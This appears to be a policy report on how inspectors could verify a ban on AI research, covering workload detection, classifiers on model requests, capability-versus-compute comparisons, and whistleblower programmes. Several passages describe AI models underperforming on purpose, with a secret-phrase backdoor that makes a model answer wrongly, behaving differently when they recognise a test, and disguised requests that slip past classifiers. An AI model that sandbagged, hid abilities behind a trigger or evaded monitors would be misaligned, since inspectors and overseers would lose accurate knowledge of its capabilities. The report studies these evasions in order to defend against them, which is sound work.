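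The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%. That would be a serious problem for someone training a large model, but an experiment that normally takes 3.6 days on eight H100s would still finish in five to twelve days.

False alarms would be a problem at a large company. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, though the true rate could be quite different because this estimate rests on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together. That would still catch a large training run but could miss an experiment on eight chips.

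Even a perfect training detector could not identify forbidden research. Suppose two teams train the same small model on the same chips, one using an optimiser from 2015 and the other using an optimiser invented last week. Both runs have forward passes, backward passes and updates, and may draw almost the same power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates classifying a workload from verifying details such as the properties of the model or its data, and treats them as needing different technology. The studies above are about classification. Unless an agreement banned all new training, inspectors could learn from classification only which chips had been training and whether the company had declared it. They would then have to examine the code for forbidden methods.

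### Screening requests for research help

Monitoring for training would also miss much of the work that AI agents do. An agent that designs a new optimiser and writes the code is only running inference, and its power use looks much like that of an agent doing an unrelated task. Inspectors would have to read the agent's text to tell the difference.

Scher suggests running classifiers on all of a model's inputs and outputs, including its use of software tools. Many AI companies already do this to catch prohibited uses, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list. It would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the classifier had been run on all of the text. The working draft treats using a model for banned research as the hardest case its system must handle, because the company is running an approved model on declared chips and only the use breaks the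 rules.

The classifier would also have to distinguish banned research from permitted work, which is difficult for every other check too. A student and a researcher with a forbidden project may both ask why an optimiser is failing, and an engineer at a bank may want help making a fraud detector train faster. Someone hiding banned research could disguise the subject of a request, which Scher compares to the jailbreaks people already use against companies' classifiers. If classifiers reported only suspected violations, most customers' conversations would stay private, but many of the false alarms would involve students and engineers.

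An agreement could instead allow monitored chips to run only approved models that are incapable of AI research. Scher considers several ways to produce such models, including filtering their training data, removing their knowledge of AI research, and training them to refuse AI research tasks. None is robust yet. Inspectors would also need proof of which model a chip was running, and Scher notes that the closest precedent, digital locks on films and music, has a poor record.

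Neither approach would affect someone who ran a downloaded model on private chips.

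## Comparing a model's capability with its declared compute

Inspectors can also compare a finished model's capability with the compute its developer declared. If a company declares that it trained a model with 10^24 FLOP and used only methods known before the ban, the model should be about as capable as other models made that way. If it is much more capable, the company may have used a better method, or more computation than it declared. Inspectors could notice this without understanding the method, so the comparison might catch something code reviewers missed.

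### The calculation

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score on a capability index. Inspectors would start with models built using methods known when the ban began, and fit a straight line to their scores:

S = a + b log10(C)

Here S is the score, C is the training compute in FLOP, and b is the number of points that a model gains from ten times as much compute. A new model has a score S_n and declared compute C_d. Rearranging the equation gives the compute that the old methods would have needed to reach the new model's score:

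C_ref = 10^((S_n − a) / b)

Inspectors then divide C_ref by C_d. For an honest company, the ratio should be close to 1.

Suppose a is −86 and b is 9. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP should score −86 + 9 × 24 = 130. A company declares 10^24 FLOP, but its model scores 137. Reaching that score with the old methods would have taken 10^((137 + 86) / 9), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ratio is about 6. Before the ban, methods improved by that much in about a year.

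Whether a ratio of 6 should worry inspectors depends on how wrong it could be. If the error is at most a factor of 3 in either direction, the true ratio is between 2 and 18, and even 2 is suspicious. If the error could be a factor of 10, the true ratio is between 0.6 and 60, and the company may have done nothing unusual. The index rises 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a factor of 3 is only 4.3 points. Inspectors would therefore have to predict the score of a compliant company's model to within about four points to notice a year of forbidden progress.

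### The capability index

A single benchmark would be a poor yardstick, because strong models all get nearly full marks on an easy one and weak models all get close to zero on a hard one. Ho and colleagues instead combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability M, gave each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and assumed that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(M − D)))

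A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same benchmark are still placed on the same scale if other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To estimate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues studied families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Converted roughly to Epoch AI's scale, their central estimates are that ten times as much compute adds 9 points and a year of better methods adds 7. The example above uses these figures.

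The scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of three points changes the ratio by a factor of more than 2, which is most of the factor of 3 that inspectors can tolerate.

A single number also hides how companies specialise. Ho and colleagues found that, given their overall capability, Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse than expected on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If the index contained mostly coding tests, a company that had always concentrated on coding would appear to have found a better method. Inspectors could partly avoid this by comparing each company's new models with its older ones.

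### Why estimates of progress differ

The slope b is a bigger problem than the scores. For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues had usable data on only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The table shows what a gap of 7 points would mean with each family's slope, and with a slope fitted to every model whose training compute they could estimate.

| Models used to fit the slope | Points per tenfold compute | Ratio for a 7-point gap |
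|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Average of the three families | 9.2 | 6 |
| LLaMA | 9.9 | 5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 11 | 4 |
| All models | 12 | 4 |

The same model on the same day could have a ratio of 4 or 12. The last row is probably biased, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Fitting one line to all of them attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods, so b is too high and a violation looks smaller than it is.

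Differences in the slope also explain much of the disagreement about the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold a year, but they get about 20-fold with the LLaMA 3.1 slope, and fitting one line to all models gives 2.7-fold. The estimate also depends on which new models are used. It is sixfold for the most capable models over time and about ninefold for the models that get the most from their compute.

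Other researchers estimate the least compute a later model needs to match an older one. Their figures for the yearly rate tend to be higher, because the later developer can learn from the older model's outputs and may have practised on the same benchmarks. Estimates that consider only pre-training tend to be lower because they leave out the gains from post-training. Inspectors do not need to settle this disagreement, because they would be comparing a new model with old ones, not forecasting. They need the yearly rate only to convert a ratio of 6 into "about a year".

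They do need a reliable line. To get one, the verification authority could ask each company on the first day of the ban to train three models, with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, using the best methods it already had, while inspectors watched the chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,100 H100s could train all three in about a month. The authority would then know exactly how much compute each model had used, and every later model under the draft treaty's ceiling would fall within the range it had measured.

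A company would want its first-day models to score as high as possible, since a high line leaves more room for later improvements. That would give it a reason to use its secret methods, which would put them on record. It would also give it a reason to cheat by using extra compute, so inspectors would have to watch. If they relied on the company's own figures for its old models, the company could understate the compute.

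Even with a good line, the test would miss most individual discoveries, because most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested would give a ratio below 2. A company could use one or two such methods and its result would still be hard to distinguish from noise. The test is better suited to detecting an unusually important new idea, or a year's worth of smaller ones.

Testing several models would reduce some of the noise. If each model's ratio has a random error of a factor of 3, the average over nine models (taken on a logarithmic scale) has an error of a factor of about 1.4. But averaging would not reduce an error in the slope, which would affect all nine models. Ho and colleagues tried a related test on simulated data, looking for a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise they could usually detect it within two or three months, but they also detected an acceleration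 in 38% of simulations that contained none. They recommend using such a signal as a reason to investigate further.

### What Anthropic revealed about compute

Until the end of 2026, outsiders had to guess the training compute of most leading models. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders usually overestimate the models' training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In a reply, the analyst Vladimir Nesov halved an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models, from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000.

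An error like that would produce false alarms. If inspectors fit their line to old models and overestimate each one's compute by a factor of 2, they will overestimate C_ref by the same factor, and a company that declares its compute correctly will have a ratio of 2. The disclosure does not fix this, because it gives a ceiling for most models and no figure for any particular one. Nesov thinks the disclosure is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26.

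McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, Anthropic would look suspicious when compared with a line fitted to the whole industry, while a less efficient company could make much forbidden progress before anyone noticed. This is another reason to fit a separate line for each company.

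### What the loss records show

A capability index combines the effects of every stage of training. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). It covers only the first stage, so inspectors could use it to narrow down where an unexpected gain came from.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased model, and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven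 times as fast.

Under a ban, this fall would have looked like a major violation, but OpenAI did not publish the training compute of the 13 models, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code might also do better on it without any new method.

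Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. thezvi doubts it, but points out that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. The new tokens cover more text on average, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its models improved more before 2026, and accelerated less afterward, than the chart suggests.

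Anthropic's loss record provides a partial check. Kaplan published it in response to Pachocki, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, lists the values. Loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November it had fallen to 0.237 for the best released model, which is about the same pace, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model, which is about twice the pace. The two companies use different test texts, so their loss levels are not comparable. But the pace rose sevenfold at one company and at most twofold at Anthropic, which suggests that a change in pace is weak evidence of a new method.

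### Equal loss, unequal capability

The same disclosures show how much a loss measurement can miss. The table gives figures from 机器之心, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
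| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI made its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by training existing models further. This is a likely reason that the losses in the first three rows barely differ.

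This result is fairly encouraging for the capability test. If OpenAI had kept its reasoning methods secret and claimed to have used only older ones, inspectors would have had to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 by compute alone. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, they would have concluded that o3 needed about 280 times as much as GPT-4o. No company could have supplied that much at the time, so they would have known that something was wrong, whereas inspectors who looked only at loss would have seen a change of 0.002.

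Pachocki proposed basing common limits on loss, partly because it summarises a wide range of abilities in a single number and does not reach a maximum as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Kaplan agrees that loss is excellent for research but objects to using it as a limit. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

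Kaplan also argues that a company could worsen its model's loss while giving up almost nothing. It could change how the step size shrinks at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use data formatted differently from the test text. Later training could repair any damage, and customers don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model look worse is harder, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie about it. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily sabotage its result on a particular dataset.

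A cap on loss might also push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audit of four recent Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit as one part of a slowdown, but they think post-training alone may already be enough to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher.

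Inspectors could use both measures by fitting a second line, relating loss to compute, and comparing a new model with both lines. If the model's loss is lower than expected for its compute, they should look at pre-training. If only its capability score is higher than expected, they can concentrate on what the company did after pre-training.

### Other explanations for a high ratio

A ratio of 6 might mean that a company has broken the research ban, but there are at least six other possible explanations. The table lists each one with the pattern inspectors would usually see and the check that would help most.

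| Explanation | Loss, given declared pre-training compute | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared compute | Lower if used in pre-training | Chip logs and repeated training segments |
| Better data | Usually lower | Train on the new data with old code |
| Learning from another model's outputs | Depends on when the model saw them | Records of who or what wrote the data |
| More reinforcement learning | Normal | Count its compute and test earlier checkpoints |
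| More computation at use | Normal | Test old and new models on equal budgets |
| Benchmark preparation | Normal | Use new, secret questions |

Undeclared compute is the easiest explanation to rule out when the model is large. If it accounted for a ratio of 6 in the example, the company would have hidden 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the output of about 5,000 H100s for a month. Inspectors who count chips and check logs should notice that. For a model with a declared 10^22 FLOP, the same ratio would require only 50 H100s for a month, which a large company could hide among its broken and idle chips.

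To tell whether a gain came from data or method, inspectors could train small models with only one of the two changed. One would use the company's new data with its old code, and the other its old data with its new code. If only the first improves, the gain came from the data. These tests are affordable, since a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about three days on 100 H100s. But the second run has the same drawbacks as any small test of a possibly forbidden method.

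Distillation, in which a new model trains on answers written by a stronger one (the teacher), can make a small model surprisingly good. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* observes that distillation and artificially generated data can use a lot of compute that regulators' totals often leave out. Suppose a teacher that uses 400 billion parameters for each token writes a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding this to the declared 10^24 reduces the ratio from 6 to 3.3.

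The remaining gap may still have a legitimate explanation, because a distilled model also benefits from the much larger amount of compute used to train its teacher. Ho and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled from their main estimate for this reason, but companies often do not disclose distillation. They note that even o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Inspectors would need records of every model that supplied training data, and a separate trend line for models distilled from the same teacher.

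Reinforcement learning can raise a score very quickly. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, less than a month later, R1, which added reinforcement learning to the same base model. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gap that corresponds to a ratio of more than 5. By late 2026 reinforcement learning was a known method, so a company could do more of it without breaking a research ban. The reference models would therefore need plenty of reinforcement learning too, and C_d would have to include all the compute used for it. Inspectors could also test checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning to see whether the score rose faster per operation than it did for older models.

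A finished model can also perform better if it uses more compute when it runs. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the usual compute limits in tests of AI agents change how capable the agents appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. Inspectors should therefore test old and new models at several compute budgets and compare how their performance changes with compute. The budgets should be measured in operations rather than tokens, because a large model uses more compute per token than a small one. If the new model is better only when it uses ten times as much compute as the old one, its training may have been ordinary.

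Inspectors can easily check for benchmark preparation if they have good secret questions. They could give old models both the public and the secret tests to put the scores on the same scale, then give both tests to the new model. If it scored 137 on the public tests and 131 on the secret ones, using the secret score would lower the ratio from 6 to 1.3. Inspectors would need to replace the secret questions regularly, since each test reveals them to the company's model and perhaps to the company.

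Several of these explanations will often apply at once. For example, an honest company might have a ratio of about 6 because its data, reinforcement learning and test preparation each contributed a factor of 1.8. If a large ratio remains after all the checks, inspectors would have good reason to ask for a detailed review of the code.

### Models that underperform

A company that had used a forbidden method would want its model to score lower. In the example, the score would only have to drop by 7 points. The company could give inspectors a weaker version, or train the model to answer some questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a secret phrase.

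A hash of the parameters would show whether inspectors had received the same version that customers use. Inspectors could also buy access through an ordinary account and ask the same questions. Selling the full model would show customers what it can do, while selling a weakened one would reduce the company's revenue. Kaplan argues that this makes a capability score harder to fake than a loss figure.

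Inspectors could look for hidden abilities by briefly training the model on correct answers. Larsen and colleagues recommend this technique, called elicitation, as a defense against manipulated loss. A model that already has an ability may recover it after a few examples, while one that lacks it will usually need many more. Since the extra training also teaches the model something, inspectors should give an older model the same training and compare the improvements. If the old model gains one point and the new one gains eight, inspectors should ask the company to explain the difference. But the new model might just learn faster, and a company that expected elicitation could try to make the ability harder to recover.

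A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if no one at the company intended it to. Inspectors could reduce this risk by mixing their questions with ordinary work, although a long set of hard mathematics problems is difficult to disguise.

### Models that inspectors never see

The company could also leave its best model unreleased. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest released model scored 179.4 on its internal index, while an unreleased model scored 186.3. The gap of 6.9 points corresponds to a ratio of nearly 6. If inspectors had tested only released models, they could have missed about a year of progress at the earlier pace. In August, Anthropic already had an internal model with about the same loss as the best model it had released by November.

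An unreleased model has no customers, so a company could weaken it for a test without losing business. The authority would have to require companies to list all models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and check the list against the chip logs. The company would have to explain any long run without a corresponding model. Inspectors would also need access to saved checkpoints, because a company could delete the finished model and keep a checkpoint from a few hours earlier.

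Anthropic has voluntarily offered something close to this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor how the company allocates its compute, among other things. This could give inspectors both the score and the compute figure they need for models the public doesn't know about.

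Access alone might not satisfy another government. Anthropic's redactions in the assessment that METR published in November were meant to protect information that could help competitors, which plausibly includes a model's exact training compute and loss. Inspectors under a treaty would have to share these figures with a rival state, or at least show it how they had calculated the ratio. If a model was trained on chips that the authority didn't know about, inspectors would have no declared compute to use in the calculation, and perhaps no model to test.

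## Rewarding and protecting insiders who report

A covert project needs people to install the chips, write the code and pay the power bill, and any of them could tell the verification authority. Insiders matter most when a project leaves few physical traces. Inspectors have several ways to look for 10,000 chips, but if five people are testing a training method on eight H100s, those five may be the only ones who know. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Defectors helped to expose the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes.

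### What an insider has to know

Few insiders would see the whole violation. An electrician might know that a warehouse holds 500 AI chips but not what they are for, while a researcher who knows their purpose might assume that somebody had declared them. According to Baker and colleagues, the kinds of people who would know about an undeclared cluster include researchers, the officials who ordered the project, builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers of chips and energy, and finance and legal staff.

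A useful report gives inspectors something to check, such as an address, chip serial numbers or the name of a job in a company's logs. It should not include the code. Baker and colleagues would exclude copies of models, data and code from protected whistleblowing to protect companies' secrets. Under a research ban, a file describing a forbidden method would also teach the method to whoever read it. An insider could bring the file's hash instead. If inspectors later found a file with the same hash, they would know the insider had seen it.

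### The decision to report

An insider who thought about this purely as a bet would report if

q(R + V) > L + cH

Here q is the chance that inspectors believe and confirm the report, R is the reward, and V is the moral value the insider places on stopping the project, expressed in money. L is lost pay, c is the chance that the employer or government identifies the insider, and H is the harm that would follow, including prison and danger to family.

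Suppose an engineer would lose $3 million in pay, and estimates the harm at $20 million and the chance of getting caught at 20%. The reward is $5 million, acting on conscience is worth another $5 million to the engineer, and the chance of being believed is 30%. The table shows how some changes to the programme would affect the decision.

| Programme | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
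| As described | $3 million | $7 million |
| Reward doubled to $10 million | $4.5 million | $7 million |
| Chance of getting caught cut to 5% | $3 million | $4 million |
| Chance of being believed raised to 70% | $7 million | $7 million |
| Both of the last two changes | $7 million | $4 million |

With these invented numbers, the reward alone would have to exceed $18 million to change the engineer's mind, but a safer channel and better checking would change it without a larger reward. Real people don't weigh risks this neatly, and many would not risk a relative's safety for any sum.

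Some insiders have spoken out for no reward. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites a report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. Insiders who expect inspectors to dismiss their warnings too have little reason to take the risk of reporting.

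Leaders can give insiders a stronger moral reason to report by making reporting a duty. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 order in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Scher suggests that world leaders declare secret AI development a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders.

### A channel that a hostile state cannot watch

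An anonymous web form would suit an engineer at an ordinary company, but Baker and colleagues warn that it might not suit someone a state is watching. Encryption and Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, protect a message in transit. They do not help if a camera is pointed at the keyboard or someone has tampered with the computer. A government might also block or alter the message.

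They propose face-to-face meetings in a building that the verification authority secures, perhaps near the company's offices. The company or government under inspection would have to send relevant employees there regularly, so that visiting would not suggest that an employee was reporting something. Every visit would last the same amount of time, because colleagues would notice if one person stayed for two hours and everyone else left after twenty minutes.

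An employee might not realise that anything is wrong, so the authority could also ask whether the company's declarations match what the employee has seen. Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to do this without revealing secrets:

1. The company loads its declarations, such as training code and the compute given to each project, onto a personal computer.
2. The authority takes a hash, to check that these are the same declarations the company has made elsewhere.
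3. The employee reads the parts about their own work while someone from each side watches the room, and neither can see the screen.
4. The employee tells the authority in private whether the declarations are accurate.

If the declarations list a team as having spent March testing a misuse filter, but an engineer on that team reports having spent the month testing an optimiser, the authority has a lead.

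The company might send the wrong people. Inspectors could check publications and social media for researchers the company left out, and ask visitors questions that anyone in their supposed job could answer. An impostor could also confess. Sending every employee would be impractical at the largest suppliers, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000.

Companies would worry that inspectors might press employees for trade secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides agree on the permitted questions, so that a company could learn from its employees if an inspector went beyond them. But a company that may ask employees what the inspector said can also try to find out what they answered.

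A secret state laboratory would not send its staff to the building. But the declared researchers who visit might know that a former colleague has disappeared from public work, or that an official tried to recruit them. Baker and colleagues doubt that even a good programme would overcome a major effort to select loyal staff and tell each one as little as possible.

### What the SEC pays

Scher's model for rewards is the scheme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. When original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the people who provided it share 10% to 30% of the money collected. The scheme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

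The SEC awarded about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those 12,000, it received more than 300 tips for every person who received an award, although many of the awards must relate to tips from earlier years.

The SEC's payments to whistleblowers vary a lot. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) puts the previous year's total at $255 million. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, though awards later in the year passed $88 million. A researcher who has to leave the country needs more certainty than that. It would help to adopt the SEC's presumption that a whistleblower will get the full 30%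 if that would come to no more than $5 million and the person did nothing to count against the claim.

The rules on whistleblowers' own misconduct would need more changes. The agency reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. Under a research ban, the people who know most about a project will usually have broken the law themselves, so the authority would have to offer them immunity as well as money. It should probably refuse rewards to anyone who started or led a project, so that nobody sets up a forbidden experiment in order to be paid for reporting it.

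The agency also reduced eight awards because people had waited too long to report. Paying people a share of the fine can encourage them to wait, since a bigger violation usually brings a bigger fine. Early reports about a training method are much more valuable than late ones, because inspectors can't make people forget the method once it has spread. The authority could pay as much for a report about an eight-chip experiment as for one about the large training run that might follow.

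### Paying when the violator is a state

An award that depends on fines can be worth nothing. In one fiscal 2025 case the SEC recognised a whistleblower's help but paid no money, because it had collected none from the violator. A rogue academic with $250,000 worth of chips might never face a fine above the $1 million threshold. A state that ran a secret laboratory would be unlikely to pay any fine, especially one used to reward the person who exposed it.

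The treaty's members could instead pay into a fund before anyone breaks the rules. The fund would offer fixed awards, and the accused government would have no vote on whether to pay them. The SEC's fund for whistleblower awards held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, enough for 31 awards of $10 million. The same $319 million would buy about 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices, so a government that could afford a serious secret project could easily afford its share of the fund.

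Members could also leave a deposit that they would lose if inspectors confirmed a violation. The deposit would fund the informant's reward, though it might not deter a state that hoped to build superintelligence first. Rival intelligence services would no doubt offer insiders money too, but accepting it would be harder to defend in court than accepting a reward that the insider's own government had agreed to in a treaty.

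### Asylum and the timing of an inspection

A financial reward is of little use to a whistleblower who can't leave the country. Baker and colleagues list asylum or refugee status as a possible incentive, and Scher would also offer it to the whistleblower's family. Ideally, the family would leave before inspectors acted on the report. If inspectors searched a laboratory two days after its chief engineer had visited the secure building, the government would know the engineer was the source and could make an arrest.

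To protect an informant, inspectors could wait and visit the site as part of an ordinary round, but the project would continue in the meantime. Waiting also protects the informant less when few people know about the project, because a government can question all five members of a small team more easily than 40 people who could have reported a larger laboratory.

### Checking claims and punishing false ones

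Some reports will be mistaken, and a few will be malicious. An employee might want revenge, or a government might report a laboratory that doesn't exist to get its inspectors into a rival's military base. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for claims that the authority can confirm independently.

The authority could begin with simple checks. If an informant says that a company used 200 chips for an undeclared experiment in May, inspectors can look at the chip logs and power records for May, then question another member of the team about that month without mentioning the report. If those checks left a serious doubt, they could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site at another party's request.

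Treaty members should punish only informants who knowingly lie, because an honest electrician can easily be wrong about what a room full of chips is doing. The SEC may permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. That protects its staff from nuisance claims. But a false report under a treaty could damage relations between two governments, so members might want to make deliberate deception a crime. They would have to apply such a law sparingly to avoid frightening honest informants.

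### Legal protection in late 2026

No existing law provides anything like this programme. The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but private employees depend on separate laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that warnings about AI often fall outside these laws because the danger is not yet illegal. A research ban would partly fix this by making the research a crime.

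Proving retaliation would still be difficult. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company accused the executive of sexual discrimination, which the executive denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell the real reason for the firing.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, even if nobody has broken a law. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice the lost pay. The bill had not left committee by June 2026, when its sponsors put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still trying to add other provisions to the defence bill in November, according to *November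 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

California's SB 53 already protects some employees of AI companies, but its threshold is a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee would struggle to show that an experiment on eight chips posed such a risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies.

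The European Union gives broader protection. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. They need only reasonable grounds for believing the report, and an employer who punishes them must prove it had another reason. Putting the burden of proof on the employer would have helped in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. However, the AI Act exempts military systems and AI built solely for scientific research, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. A hidden laboratory could fall under any of these exceptions. The directive also doesn't require rewards for reporting.

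China has no general whistleblower law, but several narrower rules encourage reporting. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report threats to network security and requires officials to keep the informant's identity confidential. Market regulators can pay up to a million yuan, roughly $140,000, for reports of serious violations, and can raise the rate for insiders. These rules help people report companies to the Chinese state. But someone who told foreign inspectors about a state laboratory could face espionage charges, which carry a maximum penalty of death. Since 2023, the counter-espionage law has covered even unclassified material if it relates to national security.

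American law has a milder form of the same problem. It gives immunity to employees who reveal trade secrets in confidence to federal, state or local officials, but not to those who reveal them to foreign inspectors. Each member of a research treaty would therefore have to change its law so that its citizens could speak to the verification authority without committing a crime.

### How the number of insiders affects detection

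Suppose each of *n* insiders has the same chance *p* of reporting in a given year, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table assumes that inspectors believe and confirm the first report they receive.

| People who know | One year, 1% each | Five years, 1% each | One year, 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% | 18% |
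| 20 | 18% | 63% | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% | 0.5% |

Nobody has measured the 1% figure, but larger projects are clearly more likely to be exposed. OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Baker and colleagues note that such lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as data centre workers. If each of 287 insiders had a 1% chance of exposing a violation in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 94%. For a group of five, the chance would be small even over several years.

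The count includes only people who understand that they are taking part in a violation. If a laboratory employs 200 people but 180 of them believe they work on weather forecasting, the row for 20 people applies.

The assumption that people decide independently is also doubtful. Members of a secret project have passed the same vetting, heard the same justifications and seen what happened to the last person who talked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the vetting worked perfectly and nobody will ever report, and that otherwise each insider has a 2% chance of reporting each year. The average is still 1%, but the yearly chance of exposure for a project of 200 falls from 87% to 49%, and it can't exceed 50% for a project of any size. For a project of five, it hardly changes. Correlated loyalty therefore matters most in large projects, where inspectors would otherwise be most confident that someone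 would report.

Correlation can work the other way too. One resignation might persuade others that their doubts are reasonable, and an arrest inside the project might frighten several people into leaving together.

### When AI replaces the witnesses

Automation reduces the number of people who can report and the physical traces they leave. Suppose a project matched OpenAI's August ratio of about three days of agent work to one day of human work. If a day of each were worth the same, which is a generous assumption, 10 people could do what once took 40. If each person had a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, the yearly chance of exposure would fall from 33% to 10%.

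Some people would probably remain. Baker and colleagues expect that projects may still need leaders, overseers, and staff to build and maintain data centres. But they might know less about the research than engineers do. A technician who replaces broken chips, for example, could not tell whether the agents running in the data centre had invented an optimiser.

Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers. Developers could be required to train every AI model that does engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove the training or never apply it, but that would take people, who could report it. An AI whistleblower would also need a way to contact inspectors, and a model running on private chips with no network connection would have none.

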